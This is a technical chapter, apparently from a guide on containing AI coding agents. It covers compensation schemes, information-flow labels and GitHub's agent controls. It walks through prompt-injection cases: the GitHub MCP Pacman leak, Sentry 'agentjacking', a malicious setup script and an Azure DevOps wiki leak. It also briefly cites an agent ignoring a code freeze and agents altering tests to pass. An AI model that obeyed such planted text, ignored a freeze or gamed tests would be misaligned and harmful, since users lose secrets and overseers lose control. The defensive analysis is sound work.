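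Merging an agent's database changes is harder than merging its code. The bookshop's customers keep ordering while the agent works, so replacing the live database with the agent's branch would lose those orders. Liu and colleagues expect that branches will need to be reconciled with the main database and with one another, and they consider existing systems far from ready for thousands of nearly identical copies. Replit avoids most of this problem by keeping separate databases, because publishing an update carries over changes to the structure and leaves the live records in place.

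A branch of the live database contains real customer records unless somebody removes them first. The branch protects the original records from deletion, but an agent can still leak the copies.

### Compensation and its gaps

Compensation is a later action, such as refunding a mistaken charge, that offsets an effect nobody can erase. Perera and colleagues automated compensation in a system called RAC, which logs every tool call and pairs each tool with another that reverses it, such as a tool that books flights with one that cancels them. A developer can specify the pairs, or a tool's maker can include them in its description. If neither does, RAC uses a language model to guess them.

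When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If that doesn't work either, RAC goes back through the log and reverses the completed calls, each one before any earlier call it depended on. Ordinary code handles the order, so the model does not have to work it out during a failure.

In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The testers rigged the third booking to fail, so the agent then had to cancel the first two. An ordinary agent failed in all three attempts, even with instructions on how to recover. With RAC, a compensation system, two of three attempts succeeded. When Perera and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the Gemini 2.5 Flash they had used, RAC failed all three times. Three attempts are far too few to rank the models, but they show that a compensation system can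 itself leave unwanted changes behind.

If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification, but it is worrying because some of the most consequential tools have no compensating action. For example, nobody can unsend an email, so RAC could treat sending one as harmless.

The second is that compensation normally starts with an error. The upload of the bookshop developer's keys succeeded, so no failed call triggered a recovery. RAC users can add prompts that tell a model to look for other problems, but the defence then depends on the model noticing the upload.

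Sometimes it is unclear whether there is anything to compensate. If the connection drops after the agent requests a refund but before the payment service replies, sending the request again might pay the customer twice. Many services accept an idempotency key, a unique number attached to a request, and ignore a second request with the same number. Without a key, the safe choice is to stop. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), the system marks such an outcome as unknown and never blindly repeats the request after a crash. Zhang does not claim that the system can reverse irreversible effects.

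### Asking outside services to help

So far, all the work of delaying and compensating has fallen to the agent's side. Mraz and colleagues think the services should share it. They note that Git already gives coding agents staging, atomic commits and cheap rollback, while most other fields have nothing comparable, and they propose five features for outside services:

1. A service accepts an identifier for the agent's task, passes it on to any other service it calls, and can reverse everything done under that identifier.
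2. Writes stay provisional until the agent confirms them, or else come with a compensating action. The provisional version is known as try-confirm-cancel.
3. An agent can make a write conditional, so that it goes through only if the data the agent read has not changed since.
4. Each operation declares whether it only reads, whether repeating it is safe, and whether and how it can be reversed.
5. The service offers cheap branches of its data, as Neon does.

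The second feature would let an agent reserve a hotel room provisionally and, if it then finds that there are no flights, let the reservation lapse without anybody paying or refunding anything. It is hard to decide how long the hotel should hold the room, because an agent's task can last for hours and the hotel can't sell the room in the meantime. Mraz and colleagues suggest that provisional writes could expire automatically, but they leave open how to avoid cutting off slow but legitimate work. Hotels and banks would also have to rebuild their systems for other people's agents, and it isn't obvious that they would do so without being paid.

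*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) borrows the vocabulary of databases more directly. It proposes a scheme in which an agent's effects become visible only after all required steps and checks succeed. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for the "recoverable effects", which would leave any unrecoverable ones in place. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that researchers had paid less attention to repairing that information than to storing and retrieving it.

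### Effects that no scheme recalls

Disclosure is the clearest case. If a message containing the payment key reaches the wrong people, the shop can cancel the key and issue a new one, which stops further use but doesn't reverse payments the thief has already made. If the message contained customers' home addresses, the shop can't cancel or replace them.

The same is true once other people have acted. A publisher that receives a mistaken order for 500 books may print them before the correction arrives, and a customer who reads that an order has been cancelled may buy the book somewhere else. A later message can correct what they believe, but they may still have lost money. Even a provisional reservation can keep another guest from booking while it lasts.

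These effects can only be contained before release. That includes the seemingly harmless queries that Alcatraz could allow, since they can leak secrets too. If a system holds back messages and database writes but lets such queries through immediately, any secrets in those queries will have leaked before the system checks the outbox.

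## How injected instructions enter, act and persist

A line in a stranger's bug report led to the upload of the bookshop developer's keys. Coding agents routinely read text written by many other people, so keeping bug reports away from the agent would not have made it safe.

### Where planted text gets in

The entry points differ mainly in who can write to them.

- Issues and comments: on a public repository, anyone with an account can usually file a bug report or reply to one.
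- Pull request descriptions: an outsider who proposes a change also writes the text that introduces it, and part of that text may be invisible on the page.
- Repository files: these include setup notes, code comments and test files. If a developer has just downloaded a project, perhaps nobody on the team has read any of them.
- Dependencies: installed packages bring their own documentation and error messages.
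- Web pages and documents: an agent looking for a solution reads whatever its search returns.
- Error reports: monitoring services collect crash reports from running software, and some accept them from almost anyone.
- Tool output: this is whatever a command or a connected service returns to the agent.

Tool output overlaps with the rest of the list, since an issue or a web page also reaches the prompt through a tool. It has its own entry because people easily trust the output of their own tools, even when a tool only passes on text written by a stranger.

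One product can have several of these openings. Microsoft (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the agent in CI, could expose CI secrets when it processed issue bodies, pull request descriptions and comments.

A team can rarely close the entry points altogether. An agent that may not read bug reports can't fix reported bugs.

### Four outlets and the timing of review

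Once an agent follows a planted instruction, it can act through four outlets.

| Outlet | When it takes effect | Does review before merge come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Edits in the branch | At the merge, as far as the released software is concerned | Yes, if the reviewer notices the problem. No, if the edits contain a secret and outsiders can read the branch |
| Commands during the work | When the command runs | No |
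| Network requests and calls to connected services | When the request leaves | No |
| Text of the pull request, including comments | When the agent posts it | No, for anything secret in the text |

Edits need the qualification because pushing a branch is an external effect. If the repository is public, anyone can see the pushed diff as soon as the reviewer can.

Requests that only fetch a page can also leak secrets, since their addresses can contain them. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki and communicated with other agents.

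Opening a pull request on a public repository publishes its text. This outlet is the easiest to overlook because reviewers think of a pull request as a draft. GitHub also emails new pull requests to people who follow the repository, and closing or editing a pull request doesn't recall those emails.

### The GitHub MCP demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a case in which data leaked through the pull request itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect language models to outside services. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read issues and files and open pull requests in the repositories that the user's login covers.

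The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal projects and sensitive details about the account's owner. They filed an issue in the public repository, where any stranger could have filed one, and put instructions for an agent in it. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the public repository's open issues.

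The agent read the issues and followed the planted one. It read the private repositories, then opened a pull request on the Pacman game that included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

The game's main branch was unchanged. If the owner had rejected the pull request, the salary would never have entered the game's code, and a report on the main branch would have recorded no incident. But anyone on the internet could read the pull request as soon as the agent opened it.

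The owner's login permitted every call the agent made, and no part of GitHub's server had malfunctioned. For this reason, Invariant Labs called the problem architectural and said that GitHub could not fix it alone by patching the server. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison attributed the leak to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Requiring review on the main branch removes none of these three conditions.

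Claude Desktop, the app in the demonstration, asks the user by default to confirm each call, which puts the control in the right place, before the call takes effect. However, Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Those who keep the prompts may not read them closely either. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting that users approve roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate.

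Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the leak, because after reading the game's issues the agent couldn't have opened another repository. But a developer who maintains a library and an application that uses it often needs an agent to work on both. The rule also restricts only access to repositories, so it wouldn't stop an agent from putting a private repository's contents into a web request.

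GitHub (2025) added a different control that August. Its server now scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, such as login tokens, and blocks any it finds. This would help protect the bookshop developer's keys if the agent tried to post them in a pull request. It probably would not have caught the salary or the move to South America, because those details look like ordinary prose.

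The demonstration was staged with one agent and planted data, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. But one case is enough to refute the claim that a branch confines the effects of planted instructions. Invariant Labs also sells a product that enforces rules like the one it proposed.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Information-flow control, a much older technique from computer security, explains why review helps with some outlets and not others. Like Cordon, it labels data and passes the labels on to anything made from that data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to agents in a system called FIDES.

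Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label records whether it comes from a trusted source. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. If an agent produces an output from inputs x₁ to xₙ, then:

integrity(output) = trusted if every input is trusted, and untrusted otherwise

readers(output) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

The symbol ∩ means that only people on every list may read the result. The labels pass through the language model in this crude way because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced which parts of the answer.

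Two rules then use the labels. An agent may take a consequential action, such as changing an important file, only if the decision rests on trusted data. It may send data to a set of recipients R only if

R ⊆ readers(data),

that is, only if every recipient is on the list.

In the Pacman case, the stranger's issue is untrusted and public, while the private repositories are trusted and only the owner may read them. Anything the agent writes after reading both is therefore untrusted, and only the owner may read it, so opening a public pull request breaks both rules.

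A coding agent's diff is untrusted when it reaches the reviewer, because a stranger's text may have shaped it. The reviewer compares it with what the code ought to do, and if the reviewer approves it, the team treats it as its own. Security researchers call raising an integrity label in this way "endorsement". Review can prevent the harm from a bad edit because the released software doesn't contain the edit until the merge, and the reviewer can inspect all of it before then.

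No such step exists for a secret that has already been sent out. An outsider can now read it, whatever its label says, and nothing the team does to its own copy changes that. A person can decide to let more people read a piece of data, which is called declassification, but they have to decide before the data is sent. That decision therefore has to happen at the point where data leaves the system, rather than at the merge.

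The rule about readers limits what a prompt injection can achieve. Costa and colleagues note that it doesn't prevent injection by itself, since a stranger could still steer the agent into harmful actions that disclose nothing. Some systems relax the rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent send data if either the decision to send it is trusted or the recipients are allowed to read it. A user can then deliberately send a confidential file to an outsider, but a stranger's text cannot trigger the same disclosure. However, an agent that misreads a trusted request can still send the file to the wrong person.

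Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data agents read. FIDES stopped every attack when the rules were enforced. All the designs they compared, including FIDES, were open to practical attacks without that enforcement. The guarantee covers only direct copying of data, so an observer who sees which tools an agent calls, and in what order, might still infer a little about the secrets the agent has read.

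FIDES is also designed to keep the agent's context trusted for longer. It can store an email in a variable and let the agent forward the email unread. If the agent needs one fact from the email, a second model without tools reads it and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A team may accept a yes-or-no answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because an attacker can control only one bit of what the agent receives.

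This helps less with programming. An agent can forward a bug report unread, but fixing the bug usually requires the details, and somebody has to read the resulting diff, which is far longer than one bit.

### What label tracking costs in practice

Flowsh, built by Kim and colleagues, applies labels to shell commands, which is harder because nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. It monitors which files each command opens and which servers it contacts, and adds their labels to the command's own.

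Flowsh holds back file changes, much as Alcatraz does, and applies them after the command finishes if the rules allow it. Otherwise, the user approves or discards them together. Flowsh checks network requests before they leave.

The researchers ran 17 office tasks, such as managing email and sorting bug reports, and 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. They ran each task three times with the model GPT-6.2 Sol, and built 19 attacks from the office tasks. The table gives the results when nobody was available to approve anything.

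| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Office tasks completed | Command-line tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox, with protected files and a list of allowed sites | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox, with read-only files | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

Kim and colleagues assumed the worst case and gave the attacker full control of GPT-6.2 Sol's output as soon as the planted text appeared in its input. The 51 out of 51 result therefore doesn't mean that the model always follows planted text. The assumption also makes the zero for Flowsh more impressive, because that result doesn't depend on the model resisting the planted text.

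The restrictions mostly hinder tasks that combine untrusted and confidential data. Flowsh completed only 6 of 27 such runs without approvals, but 21 when a person could approve exceptions. The bookshop's agent combines both kinds of data when it reads a stranger's report alongside private code, so a team that adopted such a system would still need somebody to answer questions during the work.

With approvals switched on, Flowsh made 1.2 requests per completed office task, compared with 6.7 for the lax sandbox when it had to request approval for everything it could not guarantee. Flowsh's first request was about the attack in 39 of 45 attack runs. But these tests used an ideal approver who always refused the attack and allowed everything else. Kim and colleagues say they have not verified that people decide better with the information Flowsh gives them.

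Flowsh also gives all data from one server the same label, so it applies the same level of trust to a maintainer's comment on GitHub as to a stranger's.

### Three cases from 2026

In June 2026, the security company Tenet Security described an attack it named agentjacking, which enters through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. According to The Hacker News (2026), Sentry accepts reports with any content from anyone who has a project's DSN, the identifier that software uses to submit them. Sentry's MCP server then returned the reports to agents "as trusted system output", so untrusted text reached the agents labeled as trusted.

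The injected instructions took effect through commands that the agent ran while it worked. When a developer asked an agent to fix the error, it ran the attacker's code on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reported that agents did so even when they had been told to ignore such instructions. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) found that more than 100 agents acted on injected text and that an attacker could have targeted 2,388 organisations.

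Review before merge could not have prevented this, because the code ran before there was a diff to review. If Sentry's output had carried an untrusted label, a system like Flowsh could have held back the consequences and asked the developer. A virtual machine without the developer's keys would have limited the damage even if the code ran.

The second case used repository files. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, published it later the same month. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) built a project with no malicious code and asked Claude Code to get it running. The agent hit a routine error and followed the project's documented fix. A setup script fetched the harmful command from outside the repository, which gave the researchers control of the machine under the developer's account and access to every key stored in its environment.

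Hall and Engelbrecht say that every file in the project passes review. This seems slightly overstated, since an experienced reviewer might well object to a script that runs whatever it fetches. But even that reviewer couldn't have known what the script would fetch, and an attacker could change the fetched content after the review without a new commit.

They propose that agents show the user what a setup command will really run, including anything it fetches. That would help users who read it, but most people ask an agent to set up a project so that they don't have to read such details. Limits on outgoing connections would be more dependable here, because the attacker's control depended on a connection from the developer's machine to the attacker's server, and a list of permitted addresses would have blocked it.

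In the third case, as in the Pacman demonstration, the attacker received the stolen information through a pull request. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes the attack on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for hosting code and managing projects. The attacker hid instructions in invisible text in the pull request's description. When a reviewer's agent read them, it used the reviewer's permissions to open a confidential wiki in another project and posted the wiki's contents as a reply on the pull request. Microsoft had a way of marking untrusted text for agents but applied it inconsistently.

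This happened inside an organisation's own platform, so a simple division between public and private would have missed it. Suppose the finance team and the reviewer may read the wiki, while the reviewer and an outside contractor may read the pull request. The contractor is not on the wiki's list, so the rule about recipients would have blocked the reply. A login limited to the one project would have had the same effect more simply, because the agent could not have opened the wiki. The review itself also triggered the attack, which is a problem for any team that uses AI reviewers.

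### Instructions that survive the merge

An instruction in a bug report affects only the runs that read that report. It lasts much longer if a hijacked agent copies it into a file that later agents read and a reviewer approves the change.

The most direct place for an injected instruction to persist is AGENTS.md, a text file in which a team writes standing instructions for coding agents, such as how to run the tests. Codex and several other agents add its contents to the prompt at the start of a task, and Claude Code does the same with CLAUDE.md. Suppose the stranger's bug report leads the bookshop's agent to add a sentence to AGENTS.md telling agents to download test data from the stranger's website. The reviewer sees a correct change to the parser and one new line of documentation, and approves both. After the merge, every agent that works on the shop's code starts with that sentence in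 its instructions, including agents whose users never saw the bug report.

Even an instruction that agents mostly ignore becomes dangerous this way. If each run follows it with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs follows it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2%, the attack has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 runs. A busy team might reach that many in a week. This calculation assumes that runs are independent, but real runs are not, since the same model reads the same sentence each time. The true chance could therefore be higher or lower. Still, a filter that stops 98% of attacks is much less reassuring when the attack repeats without further effort by the attacker.

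The merge also makes the text more trusted. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that ranks content by its author and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. Merged content ranks highest, above comments by the project's own members. The ranking is sensible if reviewers read everything carefully. But the stranger's sentence in AGENTS.md has moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top because of one approval that was mainly about a date parser.

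Some planted text may gain trust without being merged. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, includes in its second-highest trust level pull requests that do not come from a fork, which is an outsider's own copy of the repository. An agent that pushes a branch to the team's repository opens this kind of pull request. If a stranger's report shaped the pull request's text, the next agent could presumably treat that text as a trusted colleague's work, because the ranking depends on who posted the text and not on where the words came from.

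Flowsh tracks injected text across sessions by storing each file's labels with the file on disk. A command that reads the file in a later session inherits those labels. Git doesn't keep them, so when a colleague clones the repository, the injected sentence arrives without its label and looks like any other line in the file.

The Flowsh tests measured on a small scale how attacks reach files of this kind. The standard sandbox, which Kim and colleagues modelled on Claude Code's own settings, blocked writes to critical configuration files and limited network access. Only one of the 19 attacks got past it, succeeding in all three runs by writing to a settings file where the code editor VS Code looks for commands to run. The sandbox's list of protected files evidently didn't include that one. Adding it would block this attack, but not attacks on other files missing from the list. The test didn't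 measure how many later sessions would have acted on the altered file.

Reviewers should therefore treat instructions for agents as executable, even when they look like documentation. A new line in AGENTS.md can cause commands to run on every developer's machine, just as a new line in a build script can. Setup notes need the same treatment, since Claude Code followed the ones in the 0DIN project without any sign of an attack. Links in such files need particular suspicion, because whoever controls the linked page can change the instructions after the review.

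A reviewer can sometimes refuse an edit because the task didn't require it, without judging its wording. Repairing a date parser gives an agent no reason to edit AGENTS.md, so the bookshop's reviewer could refuse that part of the change and ask for it to be submitted separately, with an explanation of who wanted it. A system like Flowsh could block such an edit before review by adding AGENTS.md to the files that an agent may not change after reading untrusted text. Kim and colleagues already protect Git's hooks this way.

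Rejecting the pull request keeps the planted text out of the main branch, but the pull request's description and comments stay on the platform. An agent that searches old discussions for earlier attempts to fix the same bug can still find the text there.

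## How platforms limit what an agent may write and run

Jason Lemkin's code freeze on Replit was only a request to the agent, and the agent did not follow it. A hosting platform can enforce such a rule because it controls the agent's credentials and often the machine it runs on. If the platform gives the agent no way to change the main branch, the agent cannot change it, even if text in a bug report persuades it to try.

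GitHub documents two such arrangements. Copilot cloud agent works on a task that a person gives it. GitHub Agentic Workflows starts agents automatically, on a schedule or after an event such as a new bug report. It checks whatever the agents try to write before letting it through.

### Who can start Copilot cloud agent

A developer starts the cloud agent by assigning it an issue, mentioning it in a pull request comment or asking for a change in a chat. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent responds only to people with write access to the repository. Without this rule, anyone could give it tasks on a public project. GitHub also keeps comments by people without write access away from the agent, which removes one way to plant instructions for it.

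The bookshop's developer has write access and could still assign the agent a stranger's bug report with the planted line in it. GitHub filters out hidden text, such as HTML comments, which are part of a page's source but don't appear on the screen. This guards against attacks like the one on Azure DevOps, where the agent read instructions that the reviewer couldn't see. But the line in the bookshop's bug report is visible, so the filter leaves it in, and the developer has to notice it.

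In the summer of 2026, GitHub added automations that start the cloud agent whenever someone comments on an issue or pull request, according to a list of updates in its *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity*. Nobody has to read the request first and decide to pass it to the agent. A team that uses these automations should check whose comments can start a run.

### What the cloud agent can change

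Most of the limits on writing need little explanation once they stand next to the failure they prevent.

| Limit | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The agent can push to one branch only | It overwrites the main branch or a branch it has nothing to do with |
| It can make a simple push but can't run Git commands itself | It uses its credential to delete branches or rewrite their history |
| It can access one repository only | Text planted in a public project leads it into private ones, as in the Pacman demonstration |
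| It can't mark its draft pull request as ready, approve it or merge it | It passes its own work into the main branch |
| The person who requested the pull request can't approve it | One person gets code past review by having an agent write it |
| GitHub destroys the agent's machine after each session | A planted hook or altered package affects the next task |

Teams may overlook that the one branch an agent can push to could hold a colleague's work. When a developer mentions the agent on an existing pull request, the agent can push to that pull request's branch. The colleague then has to read the agent's commits before building on them.

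The sources differ on who opens the pull request. The *Application card* describes an agent that opens one itself, while Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* describes one that prepares its changes and lets the user decide whether to create a pull request. The two may describe different ways of starting a task. The difference matters less on a public repository, because outsiders can read the branch as soon as the agent pushes it.

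GitHub's rule that a person must review the agent's drafts now also depends on a setting. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can let Copilot's separate review feature approve pull requests, though this is off by default.

### Secrets, network access and scanning

GitHub Actions, the service that runs CI and other automated jobs on GitHub, can store secrets such as the password for publishing a release. The cloud agent receives none of these unless somebody adds them to a separate set for Copilot. The agent's firewall blocks connections to unauthorised servers. The bookshop's upload would fail because the developer's login keys are on the developer's laptop, not on the agent's temporary machine, and because the firewall would block the stranger's server.

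A team can make the agent more useful by letting it read from services such as Slack, Jira and Microsoft 365, but this can weaken the protection. An agent working on a public repository could copy one of the company's Slack messages into its pull request. The firewall can't prevent that, because the agent has to be able to send its pull request to GitHub.

The agent also runs three scans on its own code before it finishes. The first uses CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known kinds of vulnerability. The second looks for passwords and keys, and the third checks new packages against GitHub's database of malware and serious flaws. An administrator can switch the scans off. None of them would catch the bookshop's change from day-first to month-first dates, which is wrong only because of how that shop writes its dates.

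### What signatures and logs add

The cloud agent has signed its commits since April 2026. The signer computes a signature from the commit with a secret key, and other people can check it without the key. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the signature shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. This stops someone from passing off their own change as the agent's. Signing also let teams use the agent in repositories that accept only signed commits, where GitHub previously blocked it.

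GitHub labels these commits "Verified", which a hurried reviewer could mistake for a sign that the code is safe. The signature confirms only that the agent wrote the commit, so it would still be valid if a stranger's text had led the agent to write a weakness into the parser.

Each commit names Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author, so administrators can trace who requested the work. The commit message links to the session log. The log partly addresses the problem Chen and colleagues formalize, that a check cannot distinguish two histories that give it the same input. Two runs with identical diffs, one of which tried to contact an unknown server, should leave different logs. But a reviewer has to open the log to see the difference, a long session may fill it with hundreds of commands, and any data the agent managed to send will already have left by the time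 the reviewer reads it.

### Agentic Workflows: agents without write access

Copilot cloud agent can push to its branch while it works, but an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows can't. GitHub released Agentic Workflows for every repository on github.com on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). A team describes a recurring job, such as sorting new bug reports, in plain English, and a compiler turns the description into a workflow, a file of instructions for GitHub Actions. The agent can be Copilot, Claude or Codex, among others, so the limits don't depend on which company made it.

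GitHub's *Under the hood* describes a design based on the assumption that an agent "will try to read and write state that it shouldn't". In an ordinary Actions job, every program shares one machine and can read the secrets on it, so a hijacked agent could find login keys in files or logs and post them in a comment. GitHub therefore runs the agent in its own container, behind a firewall, and keeps the keys in other containers, so that the agent can use them without seeing them. One of those containers, the API proxy, adds the model provider's key to the agent's requests as they pass through. Another does the same for connected services.

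Hiding a key does not fully prevent its misuse. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, teams shouldn't rely on the proxy to distinguish the agent's requests from those of other code in the same container. A malicious program there could presumably run up a bill with the model provider, though it couldn't steal the key. GitHub caps spending on each run at $10 by default.

### One proposed pull request, step by step

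Suppose the bookshop sets up a workflow that reads each new bug report and tries to fix the bug. The shop allows it to output only pull requests. The stranger then files the report with the planted line.

1. Cleaning: the system rewrites the report before the agent reads it. It disables mentions of other users, turns HTML tags into harmless text and replaces web addresses outside a trusted list with "(redacted)". The planted line now asks the agent to upload the keys to "(redacted)".
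2. Work: the agent reads the code, fixes the parser and asks to open a pull request. A program called a gateway checks that the request has the right form and adds it to a file. GitHub opens nothing yet.
3. Handover: the agent's job ends and passes on two things, the file of requests and a patch with the code changes.
4. Detection: a second AI agent, which has no write access, looks through both for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection. If it finds any, the workflow normally stops.
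5. Writing: a separate job, which does have write access, runs a series of fixed checks and opens the pull request as a draft.
6. Review: the developer reads the diff and decides whether to merge it.

The order of the fixed checks matters because the job must finish them before it contacts GitHub. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) lists them. The job checks the form of each request, counts the requests, cleans the text, removes web addresses that the team hasn't allowed, checks the target repository and resolves references to other items. For each type of request t, the rule on numbers is:

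number of requests(t) > limit(t) ⇒ reject all requests of type t

If the limit is three new issues and the agent requests four, the job creates none of them. This blocks every issue from a hijacked agent that tries to flood a project, but it also discards all four reports from an honest agent that finds four real bugs. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* gives a default limit of one pull request per run.

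An agent sometimes needs an item's number before the item exists, as with the support ticket. Within its own platform, GitHub handles this with temporary numbers. The agent can propose an issue, give it a temporary number and mention that number in a second issue. Once the write job has created the first issue, it replaces the temporary number with the real one.

To add human review, a team can require someone to approve the proposed writes before the write job starts, or run the workflow in a preview mode that shows them all without carrying any out. Preview seems the sensible way to begin, since the team can see what the agent would have posted before anyone outside can read it.

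### Checking issues and comments before they appear

Ordinary review before merge covers only files, so an agent can post a comment or close an issue without review. Agentic Workflows puts these actions through the same steps as the pull request. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a workflow may by default create at most one issue, update at most one and close at most one per run. GitHub also says the platform blocks any action, including merging, that the team hasn't declared in advance.

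By default, fixed rules and a second model inspect a comment but no person does, so in this respect the checks are weaker than a colleague's review of a diff. GitHub chose this deliberately, and its specification describes manual approval as a bottleneck that defeats the point of automation. That argument is reasonable for a workflow that labels bug reports all day, but weak for one that answers customers in public.

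By default, a workflow that handles private data may not write to places the public can read. This rule could prevent the kind of leak seen in the Pacman demonstration, such as a salary appearing in a public pull request. A workflow's author can explicitly turn the rule off, but in a stricter mode the compiler refuses workflows that do so. The rule is a coarse version of the one Costa and colleagues applied to readers, since it distinguishes only two groups, the public and everybody else.

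### What the checks cannot judge

The fixed checks can count comments and remove web addresses, but they can't determine whether a comment is true. GitHub acknowledges in its specification that an agent may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" within its limits. Suppose the stranger's report misleads the bookshop's agent into treating another bug report, about a real fault in the payment page, as a duplicate. If the workflow is allowed to close issues, the agent closes that report with a polite explanation. Every fixed check passes, because the agent has closed only one issue, in the right repository, and the explanation contains no secrets.

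The scan for secrets has a similar weakness. It detects known formats but misses new ones, so the specification rates its effectiveness as medium.

The second model could in principle catch both problems because it processes the meaning of the text. It receives both the workflow's instructions and the agent's output, so it can compare what the agent did with what the team wanted. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it uses the same AI engine as the main agent unless the team chooses another. If they share an engine, text that misled one might also mislead the other, though the second model has different instructions and a narrower task. It has no write access, so at worst it gives a wrong answer.

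If the detection job crashes, the system fails closed, so nothing gets written. KISS Sorcar failed open when it couldn't create a worktree. Failing closed has a drawback too, because each false alarm also stops the workflow. For a detector that flags every run, GitHub's suggestions include relaxing its instructions or temporarily disabling it as a test, but a team in a hurry may forget to turn it back on.

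These protections apply only to writes that go through the system. A team can give a workflow direct write permissions or add its own jobs, and InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections don't cover either. Cordon likewise didn't cover tools that bypassed it. Somebody reviewing a new workflow should therefore check for direct write permissions and custom jobs before reading the plain-English instructions to the agent.

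### Shared folders and shared memory

The agent is less separated from write access than the six steps suggest. According to the specification, one of the system's own programs holds a GitHub token and runs Git in a folder that the agent can edit. A developer who uses Git inside an agent's clone faces the same danger, because the agent may have changed the configuration. For instance, an agent could make a folder appear to belong to a different repository.

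GitHub's main precaution is a list of folders that the compiler drew up before the agent started. If GitHub has to search for a folder instead, it uses only a Git command that reads a setting and runs no hooks. It also checks the target repository against the team's list before pushing. According to the specification, a false setting can still redirect an allowed push to a folder the agent chose, which lets the agent control what code is pushed. In that case, GitHub relies on protected branches and review.

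Workflows can also keep notes between runs, and a stranger's text could persist in those notes as it could in AGENTS.md. GitHub sorts runs into four levels of trust, from merged content at the top to none at the bottom, and stores each level's notes on a separate Git branch. A run can read notes from its own level and higher levels, but not from lower ones. Notes from a workflow triggered by a stranger's bug report can therefore mislead later workflows of the same kind, but workflows that use only merged content can't read them.

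### CI runs code that nobody has approved

Tests and build scripts are programs, so when CI tests a branch, it runs the branch's code, usually before a reviewer has read it. This seems acceptable for a colleague's branch, because the colleague could have run the same code anyway. An agent's branch is different because the platform deliberately limits what the agent can run and where.

Suppose the bookshop's cloud agent is following a planted instruction, but the firewall stops it from contacting the stranger. The agent adds a test that looks for passwords and sends them out. CI then runs the test on another machine, which may have open network access and hold the password for publishing releases. The reviewer would probably reject the test, but by then it has already run. If the CI job's token allows writing, the test could also push to branches that the agent can't.

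GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. By default, Actions workflows don't run on the cloud agent's changes until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub tells that person to inspect the changes first, especially any in the folder that holds the workflow files. That advice is right but could mislead, because an ordinary test file can do the same damage as a workflow file, so the approver needs to read everything that CI will run.

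Reviewers usually like to know that the tests pass before they spend time on a diff, but here they are supposed to read the diff before they start the tests. Many may well start the tests first and read later, in which case the step protects very little.

In March 2026 GitHub gave administrators a setting that lets Actions workflows for Copilot coding agent run without a person's approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that waiting for approval delays finding out whether the tests pass. On the settings page, GitHub warns that unreviewed Copilot code could then change the repository or read the secrets stored in Actions.

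Whether the setting is reasonable depends on which credentials the CI machine holds. If its jobs have no secrets and only a read-only token, a malicious test can waste computing time and perhaps leak the code, but it can't publish a release. Administrators can restrict the token in the repository's settings. If the same jobs also publish the bookshop's software, skipping the approval lets the agent's code change what customers receive without a merge.

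The problem is older than coding agents. GitHub calls it a "pwn request" when a privileged workflow fetches and runs code from an outsider's fork. Rules that distrust only forks wouldn't cover the cloud agent, because its branch is in the team's own repository. Treating the agent as an outsider anyway closes that gap, but the March setting reopens it.

The cloud agent can partly avoid this delay by running the project's tests on its own temporary machine, behind the firewall and without the stored secrets, and correcting its mistakes before anyone looks at the code. The team still needs a separate CI run before the merge, because the agent may have tested in a different set-up or changed the tests to suit its code. But a person can approve that run once, near the end, instead of after every push.

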